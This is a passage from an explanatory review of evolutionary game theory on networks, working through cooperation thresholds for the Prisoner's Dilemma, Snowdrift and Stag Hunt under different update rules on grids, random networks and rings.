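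On the random network, the eight new defectors are almost never linked to each other. Each has seven cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, the original defector, so it earns 7T. This exceeds 8 when T is above 8/7 (about 1.14), and defection then spreads to the next ring of players. The spread slows only when the branches meet and defectors have several defecting neighbours.

This threshold lies between the rows for T = 1.10 and T = 1.15, where cooperation on the random network falls from 0.92 to 0.64. Cooperation falls sharply again, from 0.43 to 0.21, between T = 1.30 and T = 1.35. This interval contains T = 4/3, above which a defector with only six cooperating neighbours earns more than 8.

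Durán and Mulet derived these thresholds for any degree k in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*. The cooperation level can jump only where T equals a ratio of two possible numbers of cooperating neighbours, and in their simulations on random regular networks it jumped at exactly those values. The first jump comes at k/(k − 1). For networks of degree five or more, they found that cooperation was high and steady below that value, fluctuated from there to 3/2, and was low and steady above 3/2. Segovia-Martin's results for the random network match these findings in all three ranges.

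### A block of nine cooperators

Above 5/3 hardly anyone cooperates on the grid, and the survivors stand in rectangles at least three players wide and three long. The smallest is a 3 by 3 block. Surrounded by defectors, the block and the ring of players around it earn:

```
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
2T    3    5    3   2T
3T    5    8    5   3T
2T    3    5    3   2T
 T   2T   3T   2T    T
```

The cooperator at the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. One in the middle of a side has five and earns 5, and one at a corner has three and earns 3. The best-placed defectors, opposite the middle of each side, touch three cooperators and earn 3T.

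The block grows if these defectors copy the cooperator that earns 5, which happens when 3T is less than 5, or T is below 5/3. If T is also below 3/2, the four defectors diagonal to the corners become cooperators too, because a corner cooperator earns 3, more than the 2T earned by the defectors nearby, and the block becomes a 5 by 5 square. If T is between 3/2 and 5/3, those four remain defectors and the block becomes a cross of 21 cooperators, which continues to grow.

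When T is at least 5/3, defectors no longer copy the cooperators, but the block does not shrink either. All eight outer cooperators are neighbours of the centre, whose payoff of 8 exceeds the defectors' highest payoff, 3T, until T reaches 8/3. T goes no higher than 2 in these simulations, so an isolated block keeps its size for every T from 5/3 to 2.

A smaller rectangle has no such centre. In a 2 by 3 block, the best-scoring cooperators earn 5 and the defector beside each of them earns 3T, so the whole block disappears when T is above 5/3.

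It is harder for the block to grow when S is below 0, as in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. The cooperator in the middle of a side also meets three defectors and earns 5 + 3S, so the block grows only if T is below 5/3 + S. In the donation game, where T = 1 − S, b/c must be above 4.

### Completed stars on the random network

A random network has almost no triangles, so it has no blocks. The counterpart of a block is a star, in which one cooperator, the hub, has eight cooperating neighbours that are not linked to each other. The hub earns 8. Each of the eight neighbours, the leaves, earns 1 because its only cooperating neighbour is the hub. A defector next to a leaf earns T.

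Each leaf compares the hub's payoff of 8 with the neighbouring defectors' T, so it keeps cooperating as long as T is below 8. But the star cannot grow, because the only cooperators next to the surrounding defectors are leaves, which earn 1, less than the defectors earn whenever T is above 1. In a 3 by 3 block, the outer members earn enough from one another to convert defectors up to T = 5/3.

Segovia-Martin classified the surviving clusters by shape. Between T = 1.80 and 1.95, about 76% were single stars of nine players and another 14% were double stars, in which two linked hubs have fourteen leaves between them.

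Such stars can grow from three cooperators linked in a row, with no others left in their part of the random network. The middle one earns 2, and its six defecting neighbours earn T each. If T is below 2, these neighbours copy it, and the row becomes a complete star in one step. Four in a row become a double star in the same way. At exactly T = 2 the scores tie, and the row of three should stay as it is. Segovia-Martin's census contains stable rows of three at T = 2 and at no lower value.

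This probably explains why the random network ends with more cooperation than the grid at high T. Three isolated cooperators are enough to start a star on the random network, but on the grid even a rectangle of six cooperators dies out when T is above 5/3. At T = 1.80, an average of about 40 of the 10,000 players cooperate on the random network, compared with fewer than one on the grid.

Nearby cooperators can still prevent a star from completing. According to Segovia-Martin, a hub with m cooperating neighbours wins over a defector with q cooperating neighbours if m > qT. If q is 2, a hub with three cooperating neighbours succeeds only below T = 3/2. At T = 1.6, a hub with five succeeds when q is 2, since 5 is more than 3.2, and fails only when q is 4 or more. Segovia-Martin's remark that even a hub with five fails at this T is therefore too strong when q is 2.

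### Do stable clusters simply fail to form in time?

Segovia-Martin concludes that the collapse near T = 5/3 on the grid is "kinetic rather than critical". On this view the blocks remain stable, but other shapes stop growing first, stray cooperators raise the scores of nearby defectors, and too few blocks form and grow in time to fill the grid. Segovia-Martin explains the decline on the random network similarly.

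The claim is convincing for T above 5/3. If we fill the grid with 3 by 3 blocks of cooperators separated by lanes of defectors two players wide, no defector touches more than three cooperators. Nothing then changes at any T from 5/3 to 8/3, and 36% of the players cooperate forever. Segovia-Martin's runs at T = 1.80 used the same network, payoffs and rule but ended with only 0.005% cooperating, because they started from a random mixture.

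When each player starts as a cooperator with probability one half, a given player and all eight neighbours cooperate with probability 1/512, so a grid of 10,000 players starts with about 20 complete blocks. At T = 1.67, an average of only 0.23 blocks per run survived. A defector that touches three members of a block and two cooperators outside it earns 5T, which is more than the 8 earned by the block's centre, and the block starts to break up. The tiny cooperation level at high T therefore mostly reflects how often a block has no such defector beside it, and it would change with the starting fraction of cooperators.

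Under unconditional imitation, a defector copies a better scorer however small the margin, so a straight boundary advances one row per step at any T below 5/3. Segovia-Martin instead uses 5 − 3T as the speed at which a block grows, which would fall from 0.05 at T = 1.65 to 0.02 at T = 1.66. The results for those two values are identical, which confirms that the size of the margin has no effect. Growth along straight boundaries continues at the same speed until T reaches 5/3, where it stops and cooperation falls from 0.21 to 0.0002.

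The earlier fall in cooperation on the grid, from 0.88 to 0.21, also comes from a change in the order of scores, because squares of defectors start to expand at T = 8/5. Short runs explain only part of the fall. After 100 steps at T = 1.65, the grid still had about 65 unstable clusters, and the level of cooperation had a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs. Longer runs would probably have raised the average only to about 0.30, Nowak's steady level for the same grid and rule.

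At higher T, longer runs would change almost nothing, because almost no unstable clusters remained on either network. On the random network, for T between 8/7 and 3/2, every cluster was still changing at the end, but Durán and Mulet found that the level of cooperation keeps fluctuating in this range, so longer runs would not settle it.

### Noisy copying can reverse the order

All these thresholds assume that everybody copies the best neighbour without error. *Cooperation in noisy case*, by Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, uses a less exact rule on networks in which every player has four neighbours. A random player copies a random neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp((own score − neighbour's score)/K)), where K is the noise level. If K is near zero, the player nearly always copies a higher scorer and almost never a lower one. If K is very large, the probability of copying is close to 1/2 whichever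 player scored higher.

On a random regular network, Vukov and colleagues found that cooperators survive up to the highest T when K is about 0.37. They die out at any T above 1 as K approaches zero or becomes very large. The four-neighbour grid behaves similarly, but when K is above about 0.4, the random network sustains cooperation at a higher T than the grid. Segovia-Martin found the opposite for T between 1.15 and 1.65.

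Vukov and colleagues attribute the random network's advantage to its lack of short loops. With some noise, cooperation spreads outward along branches. On a grid these branches soon meet, and a defector between two of them can exploit both. The effect on cooperation is small in absolute terms. Szabó and Fáth give the limit for the four-neighbour grid at K = 0.4 as T = 1.073, far below the 5/3 at which cooperation collapses on the eight-neighbour grid under unconditional imitation.

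The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, however, while the eight-neighbour grid has many. Vukov and colleagues therefore also tested a random network built from triangles, in which each player belongs to two triangles and the clustering coefficient is 1/3. At low noise, this network sustained cooperation up to a higher T than any other they tested, including the four-neighbour grid and a regular lattice built from the same triangles. Three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each, while a defector next to them earns T. If one of these defectors switches to cooperation, the other defector in its triangle touches two cooperators and earns 2T, while the cooperator shared by the two triangles earns 3. When T is below 3/2, the second defector earns less than that cooperator and can switch too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators.

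When noise is low, triangles help cooperation even in networks that are not grids. This agrees with the survey by Roca and colleagues, which covers many games and update rules and attributes the effect of grids mainly to clustering. When noise is high, triangles no longer help, and the random network without them supports cooperation best.

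## Does the effect of structure depend on how players change strategy?

Three studies of the Snowdrift game on a grid reached different conclusions about cooperation, mostly because each used a different update rule, the rule by which players change strategy. In 1996 Killingback and Doebeli found more cooperation than in a well-mixed population. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found less, except when the temptation T was only slightly above 1. In 2005 Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, found less at low T and more at high T.

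### One game, three update rules

*Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), an online companion to the 2004 paper, derives the payoffs from the story of the two drivers. Suppose getting home adds 13 to each driver's payoff and clearing the road subtracts 6, split between the drivers if both shovel. Two cooperators then get 10 each, a lone shoveller gets 7 and a driver who stays in the car while the other shovels gets 13. Dividing by 10 gives S = 0.7 and T = 1.3. In general, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r rises from 0 to 1 as the amount subtracted for clearing the road rises from zero to the full value of getting home. The well-mixed cooperation level is then 1 − r, or 70% in this example.

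Hauert argues that clusters protect cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Snowdrift, because in Snowdrift the rarer strategy does better. This lets cooperation survive without clusters, but it also makes it more profitable to defect next to a dense group of cooperators.

Roca and colleagues doubted that the two games differ so sharply. Nowak and May's game, with S = 0, lies on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, and the payoffs change continuously across that border. They therefore simulated Nowak and May's game and Hauert and Doebeli's game on the same eight-neighbour grid, each under both unconditional imitation and the replicator rule. Under the same rule, cooperation depended on T in a similar way in both games. In Snowdrift, the grid had more cooperation than a well-mixed population up to a T of about 1.7 under unconditional imitation, but only up to about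 1.15 under the replicator rule. Killingback and Doebeli, like Nowak and May, had used unconditional imitation, while Hauert and Doebeli had used the replicator rule.

Hauert's account of clusters may still be right for the replicator rule. Part of the contrast between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift comes from how much cooperation each game has in a well-mixed population. The well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma ends with no cooperators, so a grid cannot reduce cooperation. Some cooperators survive in well-mixed Snowdrift, so the same small number of cooperators on a grid can be a decrease.

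Sysi-Aho and colleagues used best response, with each player reconsidering its strategy only with a certain probability in each round, which kept the whole population from flipping back and forth between cooperation and defection. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, repeated both this simulation and the one by Hauert and Doebeli on the same grid and reproduced both results. Averaged over all Snowdrift games, best response on the grid gave the same cooperation level as in a well-mixed population, so the gains and losses that Sysi-Aho and colleagues found along their line of payoffs cancel out across the whole game.

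### A survey of all the games

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated every type of two-strategy game under several imitation rules, in a study first posted as *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008). They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 1,681 games for each combination of network and rule. They compared grids with four, six or eight neighbours per player to random networks with the same numbers of neighbours and to a well-mixed population.

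Besides the replicator rule and unconditional imitation, they tested three other rules. Under the multiple replicator rule, a player compares itself with all its neighbours, so it switches strategy more often. Under the Moran rule, a player chooses among its own strategy and those of its neighbours, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs. The Fermi rule is the noisy copying rule that Vukov and colleagues used.

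A 2002 survey by Hauert concluded that the effect of a grid hardly depends on the update rule. Roca and colleagues object that Hauert ran only 48 rounds on a 51 by 51 grid, while populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle. Hauert also compared the grids only with a well-mixed population.

The table gives the average cooperation level over all games of each type, when every player has eight neighbours and half the players cooperate at the start. Roca and colleagues updated all players simultaneously in these runs. The table omits the Harmony game because nearly everyone cooperates in every case.

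| Update rule | Network | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | well-mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replicator | random | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Replicator | grid | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Moran | random | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Moran | grid | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Unconditional imitation | random | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Unconditional imitation | grid | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

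The multiple replicator rule gives nearly the same results on the grid as the replicator rule (0.88, 0.42 and 0.04). So the grid raises cooperation in the Stag Hunt under all four of these rules, although only slightly under the Moran rule. Cooperation in Snowdrift falls under the replicator rule on both networks. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises appreciably only under unconditional imitation. These averages depend on the range of T and S surveyed, because a wider range would include harsher games. They are therefore more useful for comparing networks and rules than as measures of cooperation in themselves.

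The well-mixed row can also serve as a baseline for the other rules, because Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012), in *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks*, prove that the replicator rule, unconditional imitation and best response lead a well-mixed population to the same final state. In Snowdrift, however, if everyone copies the best scorer at once, the whole population adopts whichever strategy is ahead and overshoots the mixture x*. The level of cooperation stays close to x* if players update only with some probability each round.

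### Why a second baseline?

A grid differs from a well-mixed population in that each player has only a few neighbours, who never change, and those neighbours may be linked to each other. On a random network with the same degree, players also have few fixed neighbours, but those neighbours are rarely linked. Comparing the well-mixed population with the random network therefore measures the effect of having few fixed neighbours, and comparing the random network with the grid measures the effect of spatial arrangement.

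Under the replicator rule, having few fixed neighbours raises cooperation in the Stag Hunt by only 0.06, and the arrangement of the grid raises it by another 0.27. Under unconditional imitation, having few fixed neighbours accounts for 0.41 of the total gain of 0.45. In Snowdrift under unconditional imitation, having few fixed neighbours on a random network lowers cooperation from 0.50 to 0.43, but the arrangement of the grid raises it to 0.61. Comparing the grid directly with the well-mixed population would show only the net gain of 0.11.

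Having only a few fixed neighbours matters because a small neighbourhood often differs from the population as a whole. If half the population cooperates at random, a player with four neighbours has at least three cooperating neighbours 31% of the time, while a player with eight has at least six only 14% of the time. The effect should therefore fade as the number of neighbours rises, and it does under the replicator rule. On random networks, the Stag Hunt average is 0.62 with four neighbours, 0.58 with six and 0.56 with eight.

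### Why the Stag Hunt gains and Snowdrift loses

Roca and colleagues explain the opposite effects using the fraction of cooperators among a player's neighbours instead of the fraction in the whole population. For example, if a cooperator and a defector each have six cooperating neighbours out of eight, the relevant fraction for both is three quarters, even if only half the population cooperates.

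- In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, the threshold x* is 0.6, so a well-mixed population that starts at one half ends in full defection. In this neighbourhood, however, the cooperator earns 4.8 and the defector 3.6, so cooperation spreads.
- In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, x* is 0.5. The cooperator earns 7 and the defector 9, so defection spreads until cooperators are scarcer in the neighbourhood.

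Cooperators on a grid tend to cluster, so the local fraction of cooperators at the edges of clusters is higher than the fraction in the whole population. In the Stag Hunt, this can raise the local fraction above x* and start a cluster that grows until everyone cooperates. In Snowdrift, the population settles when the local fraction is about x*, so the overall fraction is below x*. This loss is smaller than the gain in the Stag Hunt because the clusters break up early instead of growing.

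In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a higher fraction of cooperating neighbours does not help cooperators if defectors have the same fraction, because a defector earns more than a cooperator at every fraction. Cooperators can win only if they have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they compete with.

Clustering keeps the local fraction high as cooperation spreads. On the eight-neighbour grid, two neighbours share three other neighbours on average. So when a defector copies a successful cooperator, some of the players who made that cooperator successful are also the defector's neighbours. On a random network, the defector usually shares no other neighbour with the player it copies, so it may end up among defectors.

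### Why unconditional imitation helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Along a straight boundary on the eight-neighbour grid, cooperators have that advantage, and under unconditional imitation they advance whenever T − S is less than 5/3.

This condition alone nearly reproduces the averages in the table. It holds for 17/18 (0.94) of the Stag Hunts in the survey, where the measured average is 0.95, and for 2/9 (0.22) of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, where the measured average is 0.20. In a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators and half defectors, a Stag Hunt ends in cooperation when T − S is less than 1, which no Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies. Unconditional imitation on the grid raises the limit on T − S enough to include the mildest Prisoner's Dilemmas.

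The replicator rule makes boundaries ragged, which removes most of this advantage. With S = 0 and T = 1.3, cooperators on a straight boundary earn 5 and the defectors opposite earn 3.9. Under unconditional imitation, the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation at once, while under the replicator rule each has only a 4% chance of switching.

Suppose one of these defectors switches to cooperation and its neighbours do not. The new cooperator sticks out from the line and earns 3, while the defectors on either side now touch four cooperators and earn 5.2. The new cooperator has a 5% chance of returning to defection in the next round, and the chance that each defector beside it will switch falls from 4% to 2%. Cooperators therefore lose many of the sites they gain, and as Roca and colleagues note, their clusters need milder payoffs to grow.

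### How much does clustering explain?

In 2001 Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod found that random networks supported cooperation as well as grids did, and they attributed this to players having fixed neighbours. Ifti and colleagues concluded in 2004 that clustering was the deciding factor, and Tomassini and colleagues found in 2006 that it played a key role in Snowdrift. Roca and colleagues point out that Cohen's group used a four-neighbour grid, which has no triangles and so no clustering, while the other two groups used eight-neighbour grids, which have many triangles. The table shows how the gap between random networks and grids depends on the number of neighbours. Each cell gives the average on the random network, then on the grid.

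| Neighbours | Clustering of the grid | Stag Hunt, replicator rule | Snowdrift, unconditional imitation | Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.10, 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.58, 0.82 | 0.45, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.56, 0.83 | 0.43, 0.61 | 0.07, 0.20 |

The grid and the random network differ little when players have four neighbours, but a lot when they have six or eight. From this, Roca and colleagues conclude that spatial arrangement matters only when clustering is high.

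The evidence is good for these grids, but it is little more than a comparison between no clustering and a clustering of about 0.4, and the number of neighbours changes at the same time. Clustering also doesn't predict the size of the effect. Under unconditional imitation, the six-neighbour grid has slightly less clustering than the eight-neighbour grid but supports far more cooperation in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Straight boundaries between cooperators and defectors help to explain this. On the six-neighbour grid, a cooperator on the boundary has four cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has two, so cooperators advance whenever T − S is less than 2, compared with 5/3 on the eight-neighbour grid.

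Roca and colleagues also tested the effect of distance between players. They rewired the grids with a probability of 1%, keeping every player's degree the same. This created shortcuts that greatly reduced the number of steps between distant players but left clustering almost unchanged. On the eight-neighbour grid, no average for any game or rule changed by more than 0.03, though the population settled sooner. So on these networks, clustering affected the level of cooperation, while distance mainly affected how quickly the population reached it.

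However, high clustering is not always enough. Roca and colleagues mention networks made of small, fully connected groups with only a few links between them. These networks have high clustering but behave much like a four-neighbour grid, which has none. Later work attributed this to a lack of overlapping triangles through which cooperation could spread from one group to the next. The clustering coefficient doesn't measure whether triangles connect across the network, so two networks with equal clustering can lead to different results.

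### Timing, starting fraction and noise

The survey also covered the dispute over simultaneous updating that Huberman and Glance had started. On the eight-neighbour grid, Roca and colleagues found that the replicator rule gives almost the same averages, and a similar path over time, whether players update together or one at a time. Under unconditional imitation, updating one at a time lowers the Snowdrift average from 0.61 to 0.51, mostly because of games with S below 0.3 and T above 5/3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region.

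They report that timing rarely matters, but it matters considerably under the Moran rule. When players update one at a time instead of simultaneously, the Stag Hunt average rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the Snowdrift average from 0.50 to 0.65. The small effect shown for the Moran rule in the first table therefore holds only for simultaneous updating.

Timing can also matter in other versions of Snowdrift. Hauert describes simulations in which each player cooperates with its own fixed probability instead of always cooperating or always defecting. In these simulations, players on a grid cooperate more than those in a well-mixed population if they update at different times, and less if they update at the same time.

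The starting fraction of cooperators also matters more under the replicator rule than under unconditional imitation. In a well-mixed population, average cooperation in the Stag Hunt is 0.25 if one third of the players cooperate at the start and 0.75 if two thirds do. On the eight-neighbour grid, this range narrows to 0.75–0.87 under the replicator rule and 0.945–0.974 under unconditional imitation. Under unconditional imitation, one small cluster with a straight edge can take over the grid, and a random start with 10,000 players almost always contains one. Under the replicator rule, no single shape decides the result, so the starting fraction still matters.

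High noise removes the grid's advantage in the Stag Hunt. Under the Fermi rule, average cooperation in the Stag Hunt on the eight-neighbour grid falls from 0.75 at noise level K = 0.1 to 0.68 at K = 1 and 0.48 at K = 10, which is slightly below the well-mixed value. The Snowdrift average stays between 0.40 and 0.42 at all three noise levels. Roca and colleagues explain that when players copy almost at random, local payoffs have little effect on their choices, so clusters of cooperators cannot hold together and grow. Their conclusion that the Stag Hunt gain is robust therefore applies when payoffs strongly influence copying.

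### Later evidence

Players may also mix update rules. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) studied a rule that randomly applies either unconditional imitation or another payoff-based imitation rule, and found that this imperfect imitation can increase cooperation. Results for either rule alone may therefore not hold in populations where people only sometimes copy their highest-earning neighbour.

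When Snowdrift is played in groups, the loss of cooperation also depends on the update rule. *Social Dilemmas*, a page on the EvoLudo website that hosts Hauert's tutorial, covers five-player games. Where cooperators and defectors would coexist in a well-mixed population, spatial structure often lowers cooperation. The loss is largest under replicator-type updating, occurs for a much smaller range of payoffs under Moran-type updating, and almost vanishes under the death-birth variant. This fits the survey, where the Snowdrift average under the Moran rule was the same on the eight-neighbour grid as in a well-mixed population.

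All the networks in the survey give every player the same number of neighbours. Roca and colleagues simulated scale-free networks, where the number of neighbours varies, with a mean degree of eight. Under both unconditional imitation and the replicator rule, cooperation increased most in Snowdrift and little in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator rule produced more cooperation than unconditional imitation, the reverse of the grid result. Under best response, the results again stayed close to the well-mixed level.

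This makes it hard to infer the cause of cooperation from its level. Roca and colleagues point out that if many cooperators persist in a population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, the network could have hubs and the players could follow the replicator rule, or everyone could have the same number of neighbours and copy the most successful one. Telling these cases apart would require separate evidence about who is linked to whom and how the players change strategy.

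## When players choose the best reply, does the network change the result or only the speed?

Hubs and clusters support cooperation under imitation because players copy high scorers. Under best response, players react only to their neighbours' last moves, so Lozano and colleagues expected best response to lead generally to the same outcome as in a well-mixed population. They wrote that the network "might control the time to reach asymptotics, but not the final state itself". Whether they were right depends on the game, the population's starting state and how often players make mistakes.

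### Prisoner's Dilemma: neither the result nor the speed

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the neighbours do, so each player defects the first time it reconsiders its strategy and never goes back. In their main simulations of best response, Roca and colleagues let each player reconsider with probability 0.1 in each step. After t steps, about 10,000 × 0.9^t of 10,000 players have not yet reconsidered. This number falls to one after 87 steps, so the last player reconsiders after roughly 90. Because no decision depends on the neighbours, the network affects neither this time nor the result.

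The game that Lozano and colleagues simulated, with S = 0, is a borderline case. A cooperator whose neighbours all defect earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, so it keeps cooperating if players don't switch strategies when payoffs tie. Only one cooperator could survive this way in a well-mixed population, because any two would be neighbours and each would gain by defecting, but many could survive on a sparse network. A tiny payoff for mutual defection, which they include in their general payoff table, breaks the tie, and everyone defects.

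### Snowdrift: the same average, different levels

In Snowdrift, cooperating is the best reply when the fraction of cooperating neighbours is below x*, the well-mixed cooperation level. With four neighbours, that fraction can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. For example, x* is 0.3 in a game with S = 0.3 and T = 1.7, and 0.45 in a game with S = 0.45 and T = 1.55. In both games, a player with four neighbours cooperates if at most one of them cooperates and defects otherwise. The two games therefore produce the same behaviour on a four-neighbour grid and must end at the same cooperation level. A well-mixed population ends at 30% cooperation in the first game and 45% in the second, so the grid must differ from the well-mixed level by at least 7.5 percentage points in at least one game.

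This is why Sysi-Aho and colleagues found that cooperation changes in steps as T rises. Roca and colleagues found such steps on every type of network they tried, at slightly different positions, and considered the differences unimportant. For a single game, though, the steps can make cooperation noticeably higher or lower than in a well-mixed population.

Under best response, the average cooperation over all Snowdrift games cannot show whether the network changes the result, because it must be 0.5 on every network if half the players cooperate at the start. Swapping the names of the two strategies turns a game with threshold x* into one with threshold 1 − x*, and the payoffs S and T − 1 trade places. Nothing else distinguishes the strategies, so a network that settles at 60% cooperation in one game must settle at 40% in the swapped game. The survey includes both games in every such pair,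 so the average is 0.5. The same argument applies to the Stag Hunt.

The game-by-game results are better evidence. Roca and colleagues simulated grids, random networks with equal and unequal degrees, small-world networks and two kinds of scale-free network, and compared them with a complete network. When half the players cooperated at the start, the cooperation level depended on S and T in almost the same way on all of them, apart from the steps in Snowdrift. The results did not change when they ran the simulations ten times longer, let players reconsider ten times less often or updated one player at a time.

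### Stag Hunt: a grid can reverse the result

In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply when the fraction of cooperating neighbours is above x*, which is about 0.43 for S = −0.6 and T = 0.2. A well-mixed population that starts with one third cooperators therefore loses them all in about 80 steps. Roca and colleagues found that the same starting fraction can lead to everyone cooperating on a 100 by 100 grid with eight neighbours per player.

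Cooperation on the grid falls at first. A player needs at least four cooperating neighbours out of eight to prefer cooperation, and with one third cooperating at random only 26% of players have that many. Isolated cooperators die out, and only clusters that happen to be dense survive. What happens next depends on the shape of their edges, as Roca and colleagues explain. The edge below is straight except for one kink, where the defector marked d stands:

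```
D D D D D D D
D D D D D D D
C C C d D D D
C C C C C C C
C C C C C C C
```

Defector d has four cooperating neighbours, one more than a defector on a straight edge.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector on a straight edge | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Defector at a kink | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

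No player on a straight edge wants to switch, so the edge does not move. But the defector at a kink switches, and the next defector in the row then has four cooperating neighbours too. A single kink can therefore travel along the whole edge and move it forward by one row. If players reconsider with probability 0.1 at each step, each switch takes ten steps on average, so one kink needs about 1,000 steps to cross a grid 100 players wide.

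The same sums give the general conditions. With eight neighbours, a defector on a straight edge switches if 3 + 5S > 3T, or S > 3(T − 1)/5 (x* below 3/8). A cooperator there switches if S < 5(T − 1)/3 (x* above 5/8). Straight edges don't move when x* is between 3/8 and 5/8. Neither do diagonal edges, where players have the same numbers of cooperating neighbours as on straight ones. A kink moves in favour of cooperation if S > T − 1 (x* below 1/2) and against it if S < T − 1.

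A run stops at a mixture when every remaining edge is straight or diagonal, with no kinks. Roca and colleagues found that the number of such runs becomes negligible as the grid grows. This is probably because a single cluster that keeps growing can prevent a stop, as its advancing edge runs into the stationary ones and gives them new kinks. If one patch of the grid in a hundred contained such a cluster, a grid of 100 patches would have none 37% of the time, but a grid of 1,000 patches only 0.004% of the time. Small populations could still get stuck, and Roca and colleagues note that real populations are finite.

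Grids with four or six neighbours never settled into a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With four neighbours, cooperating is the best reply in this game for a player with at least two cooperating neighbours. When a random third of players cooperate, 41% of players have that many, so cooperation tends to grow from the first step. Every defector along a diagonal edge of a cooperating region also has two cooperating neighbours, so diagonal edges move as easily as kinks.

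On grids, starting with one third cooperators therefore led to nearly the same result as starting with one half. Cooperation won if x* was below 1/2, whereas a well-mixed population that starts with one third cooperators needs x* below 1/3. Grids can also hurt cooperation. The mirror image of the game above has S = −0.8, T = 0.4 and x* of about 0.57. In that game, a well-mixed population that starts with two thirds cooperators reaches full cooperation, while a large grid ends in full defection.

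Random and scale-free networks shifted the results in the same direction as grids, but by less, and Roca and colleagues had no clear explanation. Part of the shift probably occurs because a player can only have a whole number of cooperating neighbours. If x* is 0.35 and players have eight neighbours, cooperation is the best reply when at least three of them cooperate. When one third of players cooperate at random, 53% have at least three cooperating neighbours, so cooperation grows at first, even though one third is just below the threshold in a well-mixed population.

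The conjecture therefore fails in the Stag Hunt unless the population starts near one half. With a different start, the grid changes the final state, and the population takes much longer to reach it.

### Rare mistakes: the same convention after very different times

Without mistakes, a population in a Stag Hunt that reaches a convention, meaning full cooperation or full defection, stays there forever. Economists usually add a small probability that a player picks the wrong strategy. Enough mistakes at once can then tip the population from one convention to the other. If mistakes are rare and equally likely everywhere, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes fewer mistakes to reach. This is the risk-dominant convention, whose strategy is the best reply when half of the others play each strategy. The risk-dominant strategy is cooperation if x* is below 1/2 and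 defection if x* is above 1/2.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how long the risk-dominant strategy takes to spread when players meet everyone and when they meet only a few neighbours. In a large well-mixed population, the starting point determines what people do for a very long time. With small sets of neighbours, the risk-dominant strategy can take over soon enough to matter.

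In *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, Weidenholzer (2010) considers 101 players who all start by defecting, with a threshold x* of 0.4 (for instance, S = −0.6 and T = 0.1). In a well-mixed population, each player faces 100 others, so 40 players have to cooperate by mistake before cooperation becomes a best reply for the rest. Moving from full cooperation back to full defection takes 60 mistakes.

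On a ring where each player has two neighbours on either side, three cooperators in a row are enough to spread cooperation to everyone. Each of the three has at least two cooperating neighbours out of four, so it keeps cooperating. The defectors next to the row also have two cooperating neighbours, so they switch, and the row grows until it covers the ring. Two neighbouring players who cooperate by mistake can already be enough if the right players reconsider first. Leaving full cooperation takes at least 33 mistakes, because any three cooperators in a row would restore it.

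Suppose everyone reconsiders in every period and makes a mistake with probability 1%. A well-mixed population of 101 players needs at least 40 of them to make a mistake in the same period, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^52. A ring of the same size needs only three players in a row to do so, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and cooperation then takes about 50 periods to spread around the ring. Both populations favour cooperation in the long run, but only the ring would reach it within any realistic time. Adding players widens the gap, because the number of mistakes needed grows in proportion to the size of a well-mixed population but stays the same on the ring.

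This result supports the conjecture of Lozano and colleagues in its literal sense, since both populations reach the same long-run state and differ only in how long they take. After 20,000 periods, though, one population would probably be in full defection and the other in full cooperation.

Speed can also work against cooperation. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, x* is 0.6, so defection is risk-dominant. A well-mixed population that starts with full cooperation keeps cooperating until 40 of the 101 players defect by mistake, but on the ring three adjacent defectors are enough to end cooperation.

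### When the long-run result differs too

The agreement about the long run depends on how mistakes arise. Weidenholzer describes Bergin and Lipman's objection that dissatisfied people may experiment more. In the game with x* = 0.6, for example, players might make mistakes with probability ε when everyone defects, but only with probability ε² when everyone cooperates and is better off.

- In a well-mixed population of 101, moving from cooperation to defection takes 40 mistakes with a joint probability of order ε^80. Moving back takes 60 mistakes, with a probability of order ε^60, which is far larger when ε is small. The population ends up cooperating nearly all the time.
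- On the ring, two neighbouring mistakes can start the move to defection, with a probability of order ε^4. Moving back takes at least 33 mistakes, or at best ε^33. The ring ends up defecting nearly all the time.

So the network determines which convention lasts, and this time the well-mixed population does better.

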